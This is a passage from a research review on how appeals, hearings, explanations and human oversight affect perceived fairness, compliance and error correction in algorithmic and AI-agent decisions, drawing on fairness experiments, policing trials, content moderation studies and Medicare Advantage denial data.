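John spoke before anyone had decided his case. A refund agent's customers often get their first chance to object after the decision. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) studied a situation closer to theirs. Its 267 participants read that an algorithm had rejected Kim's application for a bank loan to buy a house or go on holiday. Some participants read that the bank had no time for appeals. Others read either that Kim could object and send new information to the same system, or that Kim could ask a new person to make a new decision using the original information.

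Participants rated the procedure on seven statements based on Thibaut and Walker's and Leventhal's accounts of what makes a procedure fair. The average rating was higher when Kim could appeal, with a partial eta squared of 0.14. Whether Kim could appeal accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors didn't explain, which is a large effect by the usual conventions. Ratings were about the same for the two kinds of appeal.

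But one of the seven statements concerned correctability, which is roughly whether an appeal exists. For that statement alone, partial eta squared was 0.46. Participants who have just read that Kim can appeal will agree that Kim can appeal, which raises the average for all seven statements. Yurrita and colleagues also asked for a single overall rating of fairness, which would have avoided this problem, but they tested how well the detailed ratings predicted it, not whether an appeal raised it.

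The results for the other statements were less encouraging. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 when there was no appeal. This rating rose to −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new decision-maker. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30, respectively. So even when Kim could object and supply new evidence, participants on average disagreed that Kim had a say. Forty-seven of them wrote that they would have liked the applicant to be able to discuss the decision with a human.

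*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) covered both good and bad outcomes in nine surveys of about 4,200 people in the United States. Most participants rated 25 to 30 short descriptions of companies' decisions. For example, an algorithm might choose which songs to suggest or whether to pay an insurance claim. Participants used a slider, scored from −100 to 100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

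In the survey that varied both outcomes and safeguards, ratings were 8.33 points higher when people could appeal to a review board than when the company only told them that a computer had decided. A bad outcome lowered ratings by 27.43 points. The appeal in this survey and the hearing in Chen and colleagues' second experiment each raised ratings by between 4 and 5 per cent of the full scale.

Nearly all of the gain came from decisions that went badly. Decisions that went well scored 33 without an appeal and 36 with one, while those that went badly scored −4 without an appeal and 18 with one. These figures seem to compare people who took different surveys, so other differences between the surveys may explain part of the 22-point rise. One survey varied both the outcome and the chance to appeal, and its average gain from an appeal was 8.33 points. If half of its decisions went badly and an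 appeal made no difference to the rest, the gain for the bad ones would be roughly 17 points. That is substantial, and it fits the older finding that procedure matters most to people who lose. But decisions that went badly still seemed less legitimate with an appeal than decisions that went well without one.

It is also unclear what participants took "legitimate" to mean. Their ratings depended heavily on whether the person in the story got the job, which shouldn't affect whether a company is entitled to make the decision. Many of them were probably rating how acceptable the decision was, not the company's right to make it.

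In contrast, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, found no benefit from appeals in a large online experiment on social media content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the forms of appeal they tested improved participants' ratings of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their feelings of control. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, points out that this happened even though users were calling for humans to review automated decisions.

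The appeals people wrote suggest a reason. Many contested the decision itself, which is what appeal forms are designed for. But people also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automating it, and to the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore a post cannot address those complaints.

### What explanations add

Researchers have used "explanation" for several different things, and this accounts for some of their disagreements.

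In Yurrita and colleagues' study, half the participants saw how much weight each fact about Kim had carried and what would have had to change for the bank to approve the loan. This raised their ratings of the information Kim had received, with a partial eta squared of 0.22. The procedure also seemed more consistent to them, but their ratings of it as a whole didn't rise. The explanation didn't make an appeal more or less valuable either. The large effect on the information ratings is again partly built into the questions, because participants were asked whether the information was thorough and only half of them had seen a thorough explanation.

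Explanations seemed to help most among participants who knew little about AI. This finding is exploratory, but it goes against the worry that only experts benefit from explanations. Of the 134 participants who saw an explanation, 23 expressed a similar worry, commenting that more information could make the decision harder to understand, while 51 asked for more information.

Chen and colleagues never told participants why John had lost, only whether someone could work out the reason. This may be why their results differ from those of Henning and Langenbach, whose official letters gave actual reasons. In the daycare case, specific reasons helped automated decisions more than officials' decisions, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiments interpretability helped humans and algorithms about equally. People may assume that an official had some reason for a decision even if the letter doesn't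 give it, but want a machine's reason stated. If so, knowing that somebody could follow the machine's reasoning would not satisfy them.

The content of an explanation matters too, because it can reveal something people object to. Yurrita and colleagues describe an earlier study by Schoeffer and others, in which people given fuller explanations of loan decisions rated the information more highly but questioned how the lender used the factors, which included the applicant's gender. In their own study, Yurrita and colleagues left gender out, and most participants were content with the facts the bank used.

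Martin and Waldman's surveys show how much a disclosure can lower a decision's rating. Decisions with good outcomes had an average rating of 33, but the average was −34 when participants learned that a decision had been partly based on race. Adding an appeal raised it only to −25. Even basing a decision on the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory, lowered the rating by more than 20 points.

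A company that cares only about fairness ratings therefore has a reason to explain only the decisions made on respectable grounds. But lower ratings can be a sign that an explanation is working. If the shopper learns that the retailer's agent treats customers from poorer postcodes as more likely to cheat, she should rate its decisions as less fair.

### Adding a person

The results on human involvement look at least as contradictory as those on appeals. In some of Yurrita and colleagues' stories, a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision whenever the algorithm had low confidence in it. This didn't make the procedure seem fairer, and if anything, participants thought it made the process slightly less consistent and more biased. Martin and Waldman found that telling people a professional had been hired to oversee automated decisions did no better in any survey than telling them only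 that a computer had decided, and in one survey it did 6.5 points worse.

Yet Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave their highest ratings to machines with a lot of human involvement, and in the 2026 experiments on human-washing, even a judge who barely looked at the case closed the fairness gap. The results may differ because of who made the decision. In the human-washing experiments, a human made the final decision, whereas in Yurrita and colleagues' stories, the algorithm decided first and the employee saw only the doubtful cases, so participants may have thought of the whole arrangement as a machine. Yurrita and colleagues also suggest this, noting that people may sort decision-makers into "a human" and "not a human". That would explain why 75 of their 267 participants asked for more human involvement whether or not their story already had some.

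Their study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. They chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, but might easily have missed one as small as the effect of a hearing in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

If this reading is right, a retailer won't reassure many customers by telling them that its staff monitor the agent, but it might reassure more by telling them that a member of staff will decide their appeal. Yurrita and colleagues found a hint of this in their exploratory results. Participants thought an appeal to a new human decision-maker was more ethical than an appeal to the original system, though no fairer in other respects.

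### Why the results on hearings and appeals conflict

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single comparison between them can show which difference matters.

| Study | What participants did | Chance to speak | Outcome | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Read one story about a stranger | Hearing before the decision | Always bad | Small gain |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Read one story about a stranger | Appeal available afterwards | Always bad | Large gain, partly built into the questions |
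| Martin and Waldman | Rated many short descriptions | Appeal available afterwards | Good or bad | Small gain on average, larger for bad outcomes |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Wrote appeals | Appeal afterwards | Bad | No gain |

The hearing in Chen and colleagues' experiments did no better than the appeal in Martin and Waldman's surveys, even though Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students preferred speaking before a decision to speaking after it, which suggests that a hearing should do more than an appeal. One reason may be that John had already spoken and lost, whereas Kim's appeal was still to come, so participants could imagine Kim winning. This would fit Avery's finding that the opportunity to speak made a procedure seem fairer but speaking itself did not. A fair test of timing would have to compare a hearing that failed with an appeal that failed.

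Martin and Waldman's surveys show that outcomes affect how much an appeal helps, but outcomes can't explain why the other three studies disagree, since all three concerned bad ones. The disagreement might depend on who suffers the bad outcome. Yurrita and colleagues deliberately told their story about a stranger, because people tend to judge a procedure by what they themselves got from it. A refused loan is easier to accept when it is a stranger's. Someone who has lost €180 of her own may give the retailer less credit for its appeals process, or she may give it more if procedure matters most to people who lose.

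Reading about an appeal is also different from making one. A person who reads that Kim can appeal probably imagines an appeal that works, with a reviewer who pays attention, but people who have used real appeals can think less of them. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (2024) reports interviews with users who had lost their accounts, especially transgender people and sex workers. They described the appeals system as opaque, unfair and unjust, and the platform as an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge". These interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they do show problems that a one-sentence description of an appeal leaves out.

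This could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit, because their participants wrote appeals. But writing alone can't cancel the benefit, because Hildreth and colleagues' students also wrote out their case and still saw the procedure as fairer for it. Those students, though, were writing to an experimenter with no stake in the answer rather than to Facebook.

That points to distrust of the institution, and the title of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper sums up the attitude well. Someone who believes that a company will do what it wants has no reason to think better of it for adding an appeal form. Chen and colleagues' refund story is a partial test, because the procedure in it was the least trusted of their three. A hearing raised ratings most there, by 0.46 points, compared with 0.21 for bail and 0.29 for sentencing. If distrust cancelled the benefit of a hearing, it should have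 helped least there. The differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a hearing makes no difference to people who think a procedure unfair.

However, John's case was heard by an arbitrator rather than the shop that had refused him, whereas Facebook hears appeals against its own decisions. The ultimatum game experiments suggest that this difference matters, because speaking backfired when the listener was the person who had profited. People who distrust an institution may therefore still value a hearing if someone else conducts it.

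Users can also distrust the rule more than the company. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name policy. Facebook's software had been systematically suspending Native Americans with surnames like his. Many of them appealed, and Brown Eyes got his name back, but the appeals didn't change the software. The community had to go to the press before Facebook changed how it made these decisions. An appeal can correct one suspension without changing the rule that produced it, and a user who sees this has little reason to call the system fair.

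Martin and Waldman's surveys provide some evidence for this explanation. When the decisions had no obviously bad basis, an appeal raised ratings by 4.54 points in one survey and 8.33 in another. In the two surveys where some decisions relied on race or the day of the week, the gains were only 1.10 and 1.65 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. An appeal seems to help when people think a reasonable procedure may have gone wrong in a particular case, and to help much less when they object to the procedure itself. If so, an appeal would be unlikely to satisfy Vaccaro and colleagues' participants, who objected to moderation and to automation as such.

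If so, people who object to the rule might respond better to a chance to change it. The 2021 study mentions earlier research on an algorithm for distributing goods, in which a contestable design consistently raised perceived fairness by helping people see the limits of any decision. In the study's own workshops, 33 people from groups that content moderation had harmed came up with ideas that went well beyond a better appeal form, such as giving those groups more representation, communicating better and treating users with compassion.

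Finally, some of the disagreement between studies may be statistical. If an appeal raises perceived fairness by about a sixth of a standard deviation, a researcher needs roughly 600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Smaller experiments will often miss the effect, and those that detect it will tend to exaggerate it. So a null result like Vaccaro and colleagues' doesn't show that appeals have no effect, though it makes a large effect on social media users unlikely.

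What people object to and the choice of questions therefore explain the findings best, and the interests of whoever hears the appeal also help explain them somewhat. Timing has surprisingly little support as an explanation, given how much it mattered in the older experiments with human authorities.

### From algorithms on paper to agents that converse

Nobody in these stories has a conversation with a machine. John speaks and a computer transcribes what he says, but he gets no reply or follow-up questions, such as when he first noticed the smudge. Participants read that the algorithm had understood him and had to take this on trust.

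A customer who disputes a refusal with an AI agent can judge this for herself. If the agent asks whether her earlier claims were for recalled goods, she learns that it has read her file and noticed what was odd about it. If it only rewords its refusal, she learns that it has not. A hearing before an agent could therefore help much more than John's hearing did, or make things worse, depending on how the agent behaves. The average effect from a story in which the machine always understands is a poor guide to either case.

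In Chen and colleagues' estimates, doubts about accuracy and thoroughness counted for much more than doubts about understanding. If this holds for agents, a customer will be more impressed by an agent that rechecks the parcel's weight than by one that says how frustrating the problem must be for her. But a customer who reads that an agent has "carefully reviewed all the records" can't tell whether it has.

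An agent can also argue, unlike the algorithms in these experiments. It might answer the shopper's recall notices with the retailer's returns policy and invite her to respond. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that contestation might work better as a dialogue than as a bare appeal, and many of their participants wanted a dialogue. But they wanted it with a human, partly because they expected a human to show compassion and flexibility in a borderline case. A dialogue with the retailer's own agent probably wouldn't satisfy them, since the agent hearing their objections would also be arguing against them.

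People's expectations have probably also changed since Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had tried to persuade a machine of anything. The researchers predicted that the fairness gap would shrink, and might even reverse, as people saw algorithms outperform humans. The studies of AI judges published in 2026 still found a gap, but people may be readier to accept a machine in a less solemn job, such as handling refunds. Yurrita and colleagues cite evidence that fairness ratings also change according to whether researchers call a system an algorithm, a computer or artificial intelligence, so ratings of "an algorithm" may not apply to an AI agent with a name and a friendly manner.

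The findings about appeals to someone else should carry over best to AI agents, because they depend less on what the first decision-maker is like. A review board that hears the shopper's case is much the same whether a scoring formula or a conversational agent refused her. In the 2026 experiment, job seekers valued having a person look again at a rejected application, which suggests that people still want this kind of appeal. That experiment too used imaginary systems, and none of its participants had to wait for the second look or read the reply.

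## Whether people who can contest a decision trust and comply more

Someone can rate a procedure as fair and still ignore the result. Retailers, platforms and courts mostly want to know what people do afterwards. If the shopper complied with the refusal, she would drop her claim instead of asking her bank to reverse the payment. If she still trusted the retailer, she would buy from it again once it let her. She might do one without the other, since people often comply only because they have no choice.

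### From fair treatment to obedience

According to research on procedural fairness, people come to see authorities as legitimate when those authorities treat them fairly, which includes letting them speak. People then obey because they see the authorities as legitimate, even when punishment is unlikely. An appeal would be part of the fair treatment that starts this process.

Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) contains the best-known evidence linking fair treatment to legitimacy and legitimacy to compliance. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as by speeding, littering or parking illegally. People who saw the police and courts as more legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly between the two interviews tended to see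 the authorities as more legitimate at the second.

These interviews show that fair treatment, legitimacy and obedience are correlated. They are weaker evidence about which causes which, because the same people gave all the answers, including those about their own lawbreaking.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that research still hasn't shown that fairer treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding, a case they first made in 2017. One difficulty is that cause and effect might be reversed. Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explain that people who already see the police as legitimate may judge the same encounter to be fairer, and that people who already obey the law may view the police more favorably overall.

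A similar argument took place decades earlier over unpopular US Supreme Court rulings. As *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* recounts, Gibson argued in 1989 that perceived fairness didn't influence whether people complied. Tyler and Rasinski replied that it influenced compliance indirectly, through legitimacy, and pointed to the correlation between perceived fairness and legitimacy. Gibson questioned which caused the other, and neither side had the evidence to settle it.

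More fundamentally, Nagin and Telep think people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from their history, family and community, so a few polite encounters won't change those views much. They also doubt that fair treatment reduces theft or violence, because nearly everyone already accepts the laws against them.

Few people have long experience with AI refund agents, so a single encounter might count for more. But someone who gets a refund by lying that his headphones never arrived already knows he is stealing, and a courteous appeal is unlikely to stop him from doing it again. Fair treatment may do more to increase compliance with rules that have no moral force of their own, such as a forum's rule about how to word a title.

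Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments in other settings had provided enough causal evidence to go ahead with police reform. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, also reads the evidence favourably, citing rigorous experiments that link fair treatment to legitimacy. *The limits of procedural justice* accepts that fairness and legitimacy are associated, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly will substantially improve cooperation.

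These assessments conflict less than they seem to. An experiment can show that respectful treatment makes people think better of the police without showing that they then obey the law. Many of the experiments use vignettes, which describe imaginary encounters, so they can't measure whether participants actually comply. The Council itself notes that people in some cities report high compliance with the law even though they see the police as having very little legitimacy, so they must have other reasons for complying.

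### A trial on the street

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), co-written by one of the two sceptics, tested the whole chain on 120 high-crime residential street segments in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned half of the streets and half of 28 officers to procedural justice. Those officers took a 40-hour course on giving people a voice, staying neutral, showing respect and having trustworthy motives, then patrolled their streets for nine months. The other officers had half a day's training on patrolling high-crime streets.

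Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. Interviewers surveyed residents before and after.

| Outcome | Procedural justice group compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Officers gave people a voice | 0.39 standard deviations more |
| Officers were disrespectful | 0.51 standard deviations less |
| Arrests by these officers | Over 60% fewer |
| Residents thought police harassed people on their street | 0.47 standard deviations less |
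| Residents thought police treated people fairly | No reliable difference |
| Residents thought the police legitimate | No reliable difference |
| Recorded crime | 14% lower |

The officers behaved better and recorded crime fell, but perceived legitimacy, which is supposed to link the two, hardly changed. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support Tyler's account of how fair treatment works. The trial could have missed a change in legitimacy smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, but a change that small is unlikely to have caused a 14 per cent fall in crime.

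The fall in crime is a little uncertain. Officers who make fewer arrests also write fewer crime reports, which could have lowered the count. But the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests. Residents' calls to the police fell by 9 per cent, which could be chance. The drop in recorded crime was no longer statistically reliable in the six months after the trial.

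Legitimacy may have stayed the same because officers from outside the trial did roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the policing on these streets, and many residents who answered the survey had probably never met a trained officer. Appeals are different in this respect, because everyone who makes one experiences the process. But the course taught several things together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of letting people speak.

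### After a platform removes a post

Platforms record what people do after a decision goes against them, so content moderation provides direct evidence of how people behave after automated decisions.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just below the higher threshold are much like those just above it, so comparing what their writers did next comes close to a randomised experiment.

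When Facebook deleted a first offender's comment, it also sent them a warning. Over the next seven days, deletion reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.12, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. They also posted 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. Over four weeks, the reduction in rule-breaking remained but the researchers could no longer detect a reduction in commenting, so people had changed what they posted without leaving.

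The study didn't vary whether people received reasons or could appeal, so it can't show whether either would have helped. Facebook also suspended repeat offenders from posting for a day, so people who were warned may have complied to avoid suspension, even if they didn't think the decision was legitimate.

Human moderators can have a similar effect. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that rule-breaking fell after moderators removed people's comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debate. Rule-breaking fell more in other discussions than in the one that had led to the removal, perhaps because people in the middle of an argument are harder to calm.

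Giving reasons also seems to help. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a Reddit study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert in which explaining removals reduced later rule-breaking. But it matters who gives the reasons and how. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit users received from 2021 to 2025. They scored each user on self-censorship (an unusually steep fall in posting) and resistance (an unusually high rate of further removals), and counted users who showed neither as compliant.

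Users complied more after a message from a bot than after one from a human. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.078 higher than after messages from moderator teams' shared accounts, and 0.045 higher than after messages from moderators' personal accounts. In most of the fairness experiments, by contrast, people preferred a human decision-maker.

Zhou and colleagues think that a bot's message feels less like a personal judgement. They also suggest that shared accounts make users withdraw because it's unclear whether such an account is a person or a machine, so appealing to it feels impossible. However, they didn't measure what users felt, and bots may simply get the easier cases. About 55 per cent of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new, compared with 15 per cent of those from personal accounts. Someone with a new account can comply just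 by waiting. The bots' advantage appeared in every category of violation and was largest for harmful content, but bots may also catch the milder cases within each category.

Longer messages were associated with more resistance, especially after harmful posts, while messages that explained causes were associated with less. Moderators may write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble, so this doesn't show that long explanations backfire. Every user in the data had received a message, so the study can't compare giving reasons with sending no message.

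Neither the Facebook study nor the one by Zhou and colleagues compared users who could appeal with users who couldn't. To learn how appeals affect behaviour, a platform would have to vary at random who can appeal, or how quickly it answers appeals. Comparing how often users break rules after winning or losing an appeal would be misleading, because many of the winners had broken no rule in the first place.

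People who work in moderation expect appeals to build trust. The practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) consider appeals and other ways of holding platforms to account essential because some mistakes are inevitable. But one of them said that efforts to make moderation work are "often orthogonal" to efforts to change how people perceive it.

### Small changes to an algorithm's answer

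People can also show trust by relying on an algorithm when they are free to ignore it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real school students ranked on a maths test, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent used them. The share who used them was 76 per cent when people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 students.

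A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47 per cent used the model, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 per cent when they could adjust them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles does very little to correct an average error of 17.5, so people probably didn't want it mainly to improve the forecasts. Those with the 2-percentile limit who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

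In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were.

This doesn't show how small a concession a company could offer and still satisfy its customers, because the participants were deciding whether to take a model's advice about strangers. The shopper can't decline the retailer's decision, and an appeal only lets her ask for a different result. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, adjusting a forecast gives people a little decision control, whereas an appeal mostly offers process control.

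Later experiments, which Irlenbusch (2026) reviews in *Human Trust in AI*, suggest that the reluctance isn't only about algorithms. Ivanova-Stenzel (2025) found that people used both human and AI agents too little, even when the agents clearly performed better, which suggests that they dislike giving up a decision. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) found that showing people how well an AI performed made them rely on it more but rarely removed their wish for control. According to Bianchi and Brière (2026), automated investment advice works best when investors can ignore it, because this keeps them engaged.

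Control can also make decisions worse. Kim and others (2024) found that managers overrode an algorithm's recommendations to pursue other aims, and so lost some of its accuracy.

Irlenbusch also describes a study by Bauer and Gill (2024) that more closely resembles an appeal. When the person affected knew about an algorithm's score and a human decision-maker overrode it, that person saw the override as a genuine act of kindness. A customer who wins an appeal might feel similarly grateful, even though the retailer is only paying her the €180 it already owed her.

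### Hearing from other people

Unlike the software in the studies of Facebook comments and test scores, the language model used in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) could hold a conversation. The study's 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, explored a map of other participants' views and could listen to recordings of people describing the experiences behind their opinions.

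Everyone then learned that each vote had gone against them. The researchers arranged this to study "losers' consent", which is whether people who don't get their way still accept a decision as legitimate.

Among people who had not had the interview, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. It raised their stated willingness to abide by the decision by only 0.34, and that increase could be chance (*p* = 0.06). Among people who had had the interview, the map raised trust by about 0.18.

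The interview itself made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't make them trust the outcome more. This fits poorly with the view that being heard makes a decision legitimate. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing, much as in Folger's frustration effect. One interviewed participant relied entirely on the result to judge whether they had been heard: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

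Exploring the map differed from an appeal because the votes weren't about any particular participant, and people listened to others before learning a result that nobody would reconsider. They could contest the AI's estimate of their own opinion in a small way, by correcting it, but they couldn't challenge the vote. There was also no factually right minimum wage for a reviewer to find. For the shopper, the equivalent would be hearing other customers explain how refund fraud had affected them. That might make her more sympathetic to the retailer's policy, but it wouldn't get her money back.

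Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Xu and others (2026) on a truck-sharing platform, where a voice chatbot called drivers to offer them work. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, drivers' response rate fell by 11 per cent. The drop was smaller when the chatbot used human-sounding hesitations. The experiment measured drivers' behaviour, but they had no decision to contest.

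None of the studies described here let people dispute a live agent's decision and then measured whether they complied with the result. To test this, researchers would need to give an agent real authority over participants' money, let only some participants dispute its decisions, and record what everyone did next. They would have to count participants who kept demanding payment separately from those who gave up.

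### When more trust is an improvement

Irlenbusch distinguishes trust from warranted trust, which depends on how trustworthy a system actually is. Getting people to rely more on an agent is an improvement only if the agent is better than what they would otherwise rely on.

Suppose an agent is right with probability *p*, a person deciding alone is right with probability *q*, and the person relies on the agent in a share *r* of cases. If she relies on it no more often when it is right than when it is wrong, her overall accuracy is

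*q* + *r*(*p* − *q*).

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, letting people adjust the forecasts raised the share who used the model from 0.32 to 0.76. The same increase in *r*, the share of decisions in which people follow the agent, would change accuracy by 0.44(*p* − *q*), where *p* is the agent's accuracy and *q* is the person's. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time, accuracy rises by 4.4 percentage points when the agent is right 80 per cent of the time and falls by 4.4 points when it is right 60 per cent of the time. The participants made better forecasts and earned more money, but only because the model was better than they were, and they might have been just as pleased to adjust a bad one.

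An appeal could both raise *r* and help people learn when to rely on the agent. If the retailer reverses its refusal after seeing the recall notices, the shopper learns that its agent can mistake a run of faulty goods for fraud. She then has a reason to challenge refusals of that kind but accept the agent's other decisions. She would not learn this from a token appeal, even if it left her trusting the agent just as much.

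Fulay and colleagues' experiment shows how much trust can rise without good reason. The researchers had fixed the result of each vote in advance, and they chose which profiles to display so that average support would match it. One participant who had seen the map wondered whether the percentages were real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording among the profiles. The recordings were genuine, but they weren't evidence that the vote was real. Fixing the results made sense for studying people who lose, but it means that the extra trust can't have been a response to an honest count.

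Compliance needs the same check. The Facebook study measured rule-breaking by how many of a person's later comments Facebook hid or deleted, and most of those decisions were presumably automated too. Its estimates also concern comments close to the deletion threshold, where mistakes are especially likely. A person would count as more compliant after a deletion whether they stopped making threats or stopped making jokes that the software had mistaken for threats.

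## Which errors appeals find and which they miss

An organisation's decisions are a poor record of its mistakes. The ones it reverses on appeal seem to be a better one, but how much they reveal depends on how many people appeal, who they are, and how often they win. The retailer's figures were made up, but American health insurers and European social media platforms have to publish real ones.

### Denials of care in the United States

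Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now get it through private insurers, in a programme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a fixed sum per member, so they keep more money if they pay for less care. Nearly all their members need "prior authorisation" for some treatments, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the treatment starts.

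Insurers decided 52.8 million of these requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. They refused 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals (about 470,000), up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reviewed on appeal (about 380,000). About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

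A high success rate on appeal doesn't show that insurers get four refusals in five wrong, because the patients who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. A lawsuit filed in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients will need after leaving hospital, had an error rate of about 90 per cent, based on how often patients who appealed won. UnitedHealth replied that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions, but the estimate has the same sampling problem whatever the tool's role.

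*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts in Medicare's rules reviewed the files, and physicians judged the cases that depended on medical need. The audit estimated that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules, so the government's own version of Medicare would probably have paid for them.

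In 3 per cent of refusals, the insurer was wrong and reversed itself within three months, usually because someone appealed. Insurers therefore corrected about 3 in every 13 wrong refusals, and the other 10 still stood. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that anyone appealed, so the ones that stood were those nobody had appealed.

These figures give rough real values for the formula that decides whether appeals do more good than harm. The share of refusals that were wrong, *e*, was about 0.13. Reviewers reversed nearly all the wrong refusals they saw, so *s* was close to 1, and the share of wrongly refused patients who appealed, *a*, was at most 0.23. If 7.5 per cent of all refused patients appealed, the rate among rightly refused patients, *b*, follows from

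0.13 × 0.23 + 0.87 × *b* = 0.075,

which makes *b* about 0.05. Some of the 3 per cent came from insurers that found their own mistakes, so *a* was probably a little lower and *b* a little higher. On these numbers, wrongly refused patients were somewhere between two and four times as likely to appeal as the rest, much as Shavell expected. The estimate is crude, because the 3 per cent rests on a handful of cases and the appeal rate covers every insurer for a whole year.

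The last quantity, *f*, is the most awkward. Insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of appealed refusals in 2019, or at least 6 per cent of all refusals, and the auditors' 3 per cent accounts for only half of that. Chance may explain the gap. If it doesn't, half the successful appeals were for requests that the auditors would not have counted as meeting the rules. If all those reversals were mistakes, appeals created as many errors as they corrected, but many of them probably weren't mistakes. If a doctor forgets to include a test result and then sends it with the appeal, the insurer can be right to refuse the original request and right to approve it on appeal.

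### Why insurers give way

Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons that have little to do with the patient's case. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the decision, this hurts the insurer's star rating, the government's published quality score, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny requests freely and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals.

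The newest figures fit this explanation. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers the largest insurers in 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals. Insurers reversed 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual policies. In those two markets, upheld refusals don't go automatically to an outside reviewer, as they do in Medicare Advantage. But the markets also differ in their patients and in the treatments insurers check.

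The 67 per cent figure leaves out urgent requests and covers only six companies, so it doesn't mean that insurers have become stricter since 2024. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

An overturn rate means little without the appeal rate, as the figures for care after a hospital stay show. The last column is the product of the two before it.

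| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeed more than twice as often as appeals over the other two types of care, yet insurers reverse a similar share of all refusals for each type. Patients who need a long-term hospital may appeal even when their case is weak. Or insurers may defend those refusals harder, because traditional Medicare pays an average of about $43,000 for a stay in a long-term hospital and $16,000 for one in a nursing facility.

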